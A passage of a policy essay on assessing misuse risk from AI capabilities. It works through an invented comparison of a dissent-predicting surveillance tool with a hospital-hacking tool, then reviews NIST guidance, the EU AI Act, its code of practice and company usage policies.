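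The best evidence about who bears the losses from mistakes is what the deployer did after an earlier one came to light. Payouts can mislead because an insurer may cover them, as in Pasco County. A high error rate justifies a lower estimate of harm only if the assessor can establish that the deployer knows the rate and loses something it values with each mistake.

The assessor also needs to know the hit rate and false-positive rate at every threshold, and who can change the threshold after the sale. If a misuser can run the tool repeatedly, a low success rate justifies a lower estimate of harm only when attempts are risky or take a lot of money or effort, when he can't recognise a success, or when failures share a cause that repetition won't remove.

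An assessor can check local law to see whether an output could serve as a justification, for example whether a flag is enough to get a search warrant, and check query logs to see whether officers already use it that way. If officers run a name through many checks and report only the one that flagged it, or never end an inquiry because of a clean result, a higher false-positive rate gives them more excuses. Low accuracy then protects people only if the judge or superior who has to accept the excuse knows the tool is inaccurate.

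Changes in behaviour are the hardest to measure. Surveys tend to overstate them, so it is better to compare places that got the tool at different times, using records such as attendance at meetings. A secret tool does not deter people until someone exposes it. The assessor should also check whether mistakes fall mostly on people who do a particular lawful thing. If mistakes are random and the public knows it, a lower estimate of the change in behaviour is reasonable.

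Little of this evidence comes from testing the tool. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, argue that risk assessments focus on the technology and overlook how it interacts with people and institutions. They suggest using news reports to help fill this gap, but their analysis of outlets in six countries found that priorities varied with political leaning in the American press. Right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use and left-leaning ones to social, economic and environmental harm, so an assessor who reads only one kind will adopt its priorities.

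Assessors can also ask people who know the deployer. In Britain, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day to rate 13 uses of AI. All four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend called it unacceptable. They objected to the premise rather than the implementation, so they would presumably have rejected a more accurate version too. The three groups that rated live facial recognition put it at medium risk, acceptable in specific contexts with rigorous checks. Most participants came through a programme on racial disparities in policing, so their ratings don't represent the public or the police.

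### Two invented capabilities

Suppose an assessor has to decide which of two capabilities a developer should restrict first. One, a dissent guesser, predicts from people's posts whether they oppose the government. It correctly classifies 70% of opponents and 70% of everyone else. The other, an intrusion tool, writes software for breaking into hospital computers, and 1% of attempts succeed. All the numbers in this example are invented.

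A government runs the dissent guesser on 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are opponents. It flags 1,400 opponents and 29,400 other people, so its precision is about 4.5%. The police hold each wrongly flagged person for two days and each flagged opponent for 100 days. The 69,200 people it does not flag stop posting about politics, which is as bad for each of them as half a day in a cell.

A gang makes 1,000 attempts with the intrusion tool, and ten succeed. Each success makes 4,000 patients wait five more days in pain, and the assessor counts each day a patient waits in pain as equal to a day in a cell. A failed attempt harms nobody.

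| Days lost | Dissent guesser | Intrusion tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or working outputs | 140,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong or failed outputs | 58,800 | 0 |
| Deterred speech | 34,600 | 0 |
| Total | 233,400 | 200,000 |

An assessor who counts only the outputs that work will rank the intrusion tool as far more harmful than the dissent guesser. Counting the dissent guesser's wrong flags as well brings its total to 198,800 days, almost level with the intrusion tool's 200,000. Adding deterred speech puts the dissent guesser ahead by about a sixth.

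That lead depends on two values that nobody knows well. The next table gives the dissent guesser's total under different assumptions about them.

| A wrong flag costs | No deterred speech | Half a day each | Two days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 147,350 | 181,950 | 285,750 |
| Two days | 198,800 | 233,400 | 337,200 |
| Ten days | 434,000 | 468,600 | 572,400 |

The dissent guesser ranks first in six of the nine cases. If each instance of deterred speech counts as half a day lost, the ranking reverses once each wrong flag counts as more than about 21 hours lost. This threshold is more useful than either total, because an assessor can find out how long the police usually hold people and compare the two.

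Assumptions about the gang matter even more. If it makes 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000 at the same success rate, the intrusion tool causes two million days of harm, more than any figure in the table. With 1,000 attempts and half the success rate, the tool causes 100,000 days, less than any of them. Counting wrong flags and deterred speech can therefore change the ranking of capabilities that are about equally dangerous, but it won't put a crude surveillance tool above one that can close hundreds of hospitals.

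The dissent guesser's accuracy has little effect on the harm it causes. A coin toss would cause 223,000 days of harm, while the guesser causes 228,200 at 60% accuracy and 243,800 at 90%. As accuracy rises, the police hold fewer bystanders, but they jail more opponents and leave more people free but afraid.

This assumes that the government would act on a tool no more accurate than a coin toss as readily as on a good one. If the chance that errors would make it give up the tool is more than about one in seven, the expected harm falls below 200,000 days and the intrusion tool ranks first again. So the assessor should probably spend the most effort on finding out who bears the consequences of the tool's errors.

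### NIST's draft and the EU's code of practice

The main official US guidance on misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and still a second draft. Comments closed in March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). No final version seems to have appeared, though NIST has since published other guidance on evaluating AI systems.

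NIST recommends that developers write a threat profile for each likely misuse. The profile covers who would misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how far the model helps with each task, and what harm results. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, compared with what the misuser could do using existing tools. NIST also advises developers to consider misusers' motives, and stresses that the risk does not depend on the model alone. The five questions would fit easily into such a profile.

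The dissent guesser might never get such an assessment. NIST's draft covers threats to public safety and national security, such as weapons, hacking and sexual images of real people, and leaves out accidental harm. Wrongful detention by the police is hard to place in that scheme, as it was in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. NIST also suggests starting with tests that take few resources and can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability, then moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time could pass as harmless in the first tests, before anyone had asked what harm its mistakes would cause.

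Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can sign a European Union code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk. They must always consider four risks, which do not include surveillance: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation.

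Signatories also have to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact" capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A dissent guesser that runs on a three-year-old model would therefore fall outside the code, even if many people were jailed because of its guesses. Signatories mostly judge whether a risk is acceptable by tiers of model capability, which suits the intrusion tool much better than the dissent guesser.

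A company that wanted to count the harm from errors would still find some support in the code. It lists "lack of performance reliability" and the use of a model for work it isn't suited to as possible sources of risk. It also suggests gathering evidence through interviews with lay people and community consultations, which could reveal whether people have been deterred from speaking. Civil society groups had wanted more, and complained in a joint letter (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025) that an earlier draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final text is somewhat firmer, because signatories must draw on these risks when they compile their list, but each company still decides which of them qualify.

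### The AI Act

The AI Act treats unreliability as a reason to worry. Article 5 bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It also bans inferring people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 lists the "limited reliability" of emotion recognition, and the discrimination that could result, among the reasons for concern.

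The Act does not apply this reasoning consistently. It bans managers from using emotion detectors but not border guards, whose detectors are no more reliable. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reported on this gap in 2024, citing an anonymous EU official who was worried about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build a lie detector for travellers. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) calls the narrow ban a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, given the EU's own doubts about the science. The word "solely" also limits the ban on crime prediction, so a police force may be able to keep its software if it adds relevant facts about a person's conduct to the profile.

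Such software then counts as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, though the Act sets no minimum figure. They were due to comply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this. The delay includes systems for law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The accuracy requirement will therefore not apply to police software in this category until 2 December 2027, the new date given in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

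The amendment kept the bans on crime prediction and emotion recognition. According to a European Commission review, these bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for enforcing them since August 2026. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Almost everyone would agree that a faked nude picture can do harm even though it is false.

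None of these bans would cover the dissent guesser. It doesn't predict crimes or read emotions, and the Act's ban on inferring political opinions covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces. The dissent guesser would probably count as high-risk if the police used it to investigate offences, but the Act would not apply if a security service used it purely for national security.

### What companies prohibit and what they disclose

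The leading developers' own rules are stricter here because they depend on what a customer does with a model, not on how well it works. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit face-recognition databases built without consent, live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and profiling that infers sensitive attributes. They also prohibit predicting crime solely from personal traits or profiling, a rule that closely follows the AI Act. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking people's location, emotional state or communications without their consent, and gives predictive policing and face recognition as examples. Google's more general policy of December 2024 prohibits monitoring people without their consent but does not single out the police.

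All three policies appear to forbid the dissent guesser at any level of accuracy, but enforcing them is difficult. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for software that searched social media for calls to protest, apparently for the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could ban the accounts without finding out whether the software worked. But the software appeared to run on one of Meta's models, which anyone can download, so the bans would not have stopped it from running. Anthropic has also said that it may relax some restrictions by contract for selected government agencies.

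Companies' financial filings give some idea of which harms they regard as their own problem. In the United States, listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either point.

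Companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as false chatbot answers and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large. In the category that covers disinformation and surveillance, they left out the risk in 62 of 64 incidents. Companies that only deployed a system had warned of the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that supplied one.

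Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that a harm tends to appear in filings when someone can make the company pay for it. A person whose data leaks can complain or sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when surveillance makes a whole town more cautious. The study can't separate surveillance from disinformation, leaves out companies that weren't publicly listed, such as OpenAI, and uses language models to classify most of the material. A company that leaves out a harm to the public isn't necessarily breaking the rules, since the filings exist to protect investors. But an assessor who starts from a supplier's list of risks will probably be starting from one that omits wrong flags and deterred speech.

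### Matching the safeguard to the mechanism

Accuracy standards help prevent mistaken trust if they use the right measure. A truthful label calling the dissent guesser 70% accurate would mislead most buyers, because more than 95% of its flags are wrong. A useful standard would require the supplier to state the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, at the threshold and base rate the buyer expects. It should also require a check against evidence independent of the tool.

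An indifferent deployer can read the same label and keep acting on the flags. The remedy is to raise its loss from a wrong flag or reduce its gain from a right one. The dissent guesser produces 21 wrong flags for each right one, so by the earlier rule, the government stops benefiting from acting on them once it loses more from a wrong flag than 1/21 of what it gains from a right one. Modest compensation could achieve that if every wrongly flagged person received it. If only one in 50 wins a claim, each award has to cost the government about 2.4 times what it gains from a right flag. A cheap appeal that most people can use may therefore deter the government more than a famous lawsuit.

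Large awards can work too. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Courts can also refuse to admit a tool's output as evidence. This makes a correct flag less useful to an agency that needs convictions, but it doesn't affect an agency that is satisfied with holding someone in a cell for two days.

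When an official uses an output as a pretext, the official has to prove independent grounds for suspicion. A rule could require officers to record why they suspect someone before they run the search, and to give the court a log of every check they ran. A judge who sees 19 clean results next to a single flag will give the flag little weight. The AI Act has a version of this idea, since its ban on crime prediction exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The independent grounds must explain why the officer picked this person, so a traffic offence that explains only the stop is not enough.

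When predictions can confirm themselves, a risk assessment needs separate records of what officers found because the software sent them there. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs become the data for later outputs. That duty has also been postponed until December 2027.

Better accuracy does little to help people who have stopped speaking. They need to know that the police will not collect or keep what they write, so the safeguard is a public limit on collection, with deletion dates that outsiders can check. In the example, a rule that stopped the government from gathering political posts would prevent all 233,400 days of harm. A standard that raised the tool's accuracy from 70% to 90% would spare 19,600 people a wrongful detention, but 400 more opponents would be jailed for 100 days each.

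These remedies mostly depend on courts that can give orders to the police. Where no such courts exist, the developer's decision about whom to supply may be the last safeguard that works, and the developer can't make that decision if anyone can download the model.

### If every crude tool counts as dangerous

An assessor who counts every harm that a wrong output could cause may end up with an endless list. People can also use horoscopes and dowsing rods to accuse an innocent person, and a government could always choose its victims by tossing a coin. If all these methods count as dangerous capabilities, the assessment no longer helps anyone decide what to restrict.

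NIST's comparison with existing tools resolves much of this objection. The relevant harm is what a capability adds to the harm the misuser could and would cause anyway. Suppose that before the police had the dissent guesser, they relied on informers who named 5,000 people, 500 of them opponents. With the same assumed harms, the informers caused 106,500 days of harm. Replacing them with the software adds 126,900 days.

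People were already afraid of the informers, and the speech this deterred made up almost half of the informers' total. The software doesn't deter more speech, so all of the additional harm comes from detentions. If people had felt free to speak before, the comparison would have to include deterred speech. The intrusion tool adds 100,000 days and ranks second if the gang could already break into five hospitals per 1,000 attempts, but it adds 200,000 days and ranks first if the gang could not have attacked at all without it.

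This step excludes most crude tools, because anyone who would act on them would have acted anyway. It also excludes a coin toss, but it may not exclude software that is no more accurate. Officials who would be embarrassed to draw names by lot might detain the same number of people based on a computer's output, and might get through the list much faster. The software adds harm through its speed and reputation, which an accuracy test doesn't measure.

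The choice of baseline can also hide harm. NIST allows developers to compare a new model with existing ones. If ten companies sell software of similar quality that guesses who holds dissenting views, each can show that its product adds almost no risk, because the police could buy from the other nine. Each company would be right, but the police would still have the software. For a regulator, the better comparison is with what the police would do if none of the ten products were on sale.
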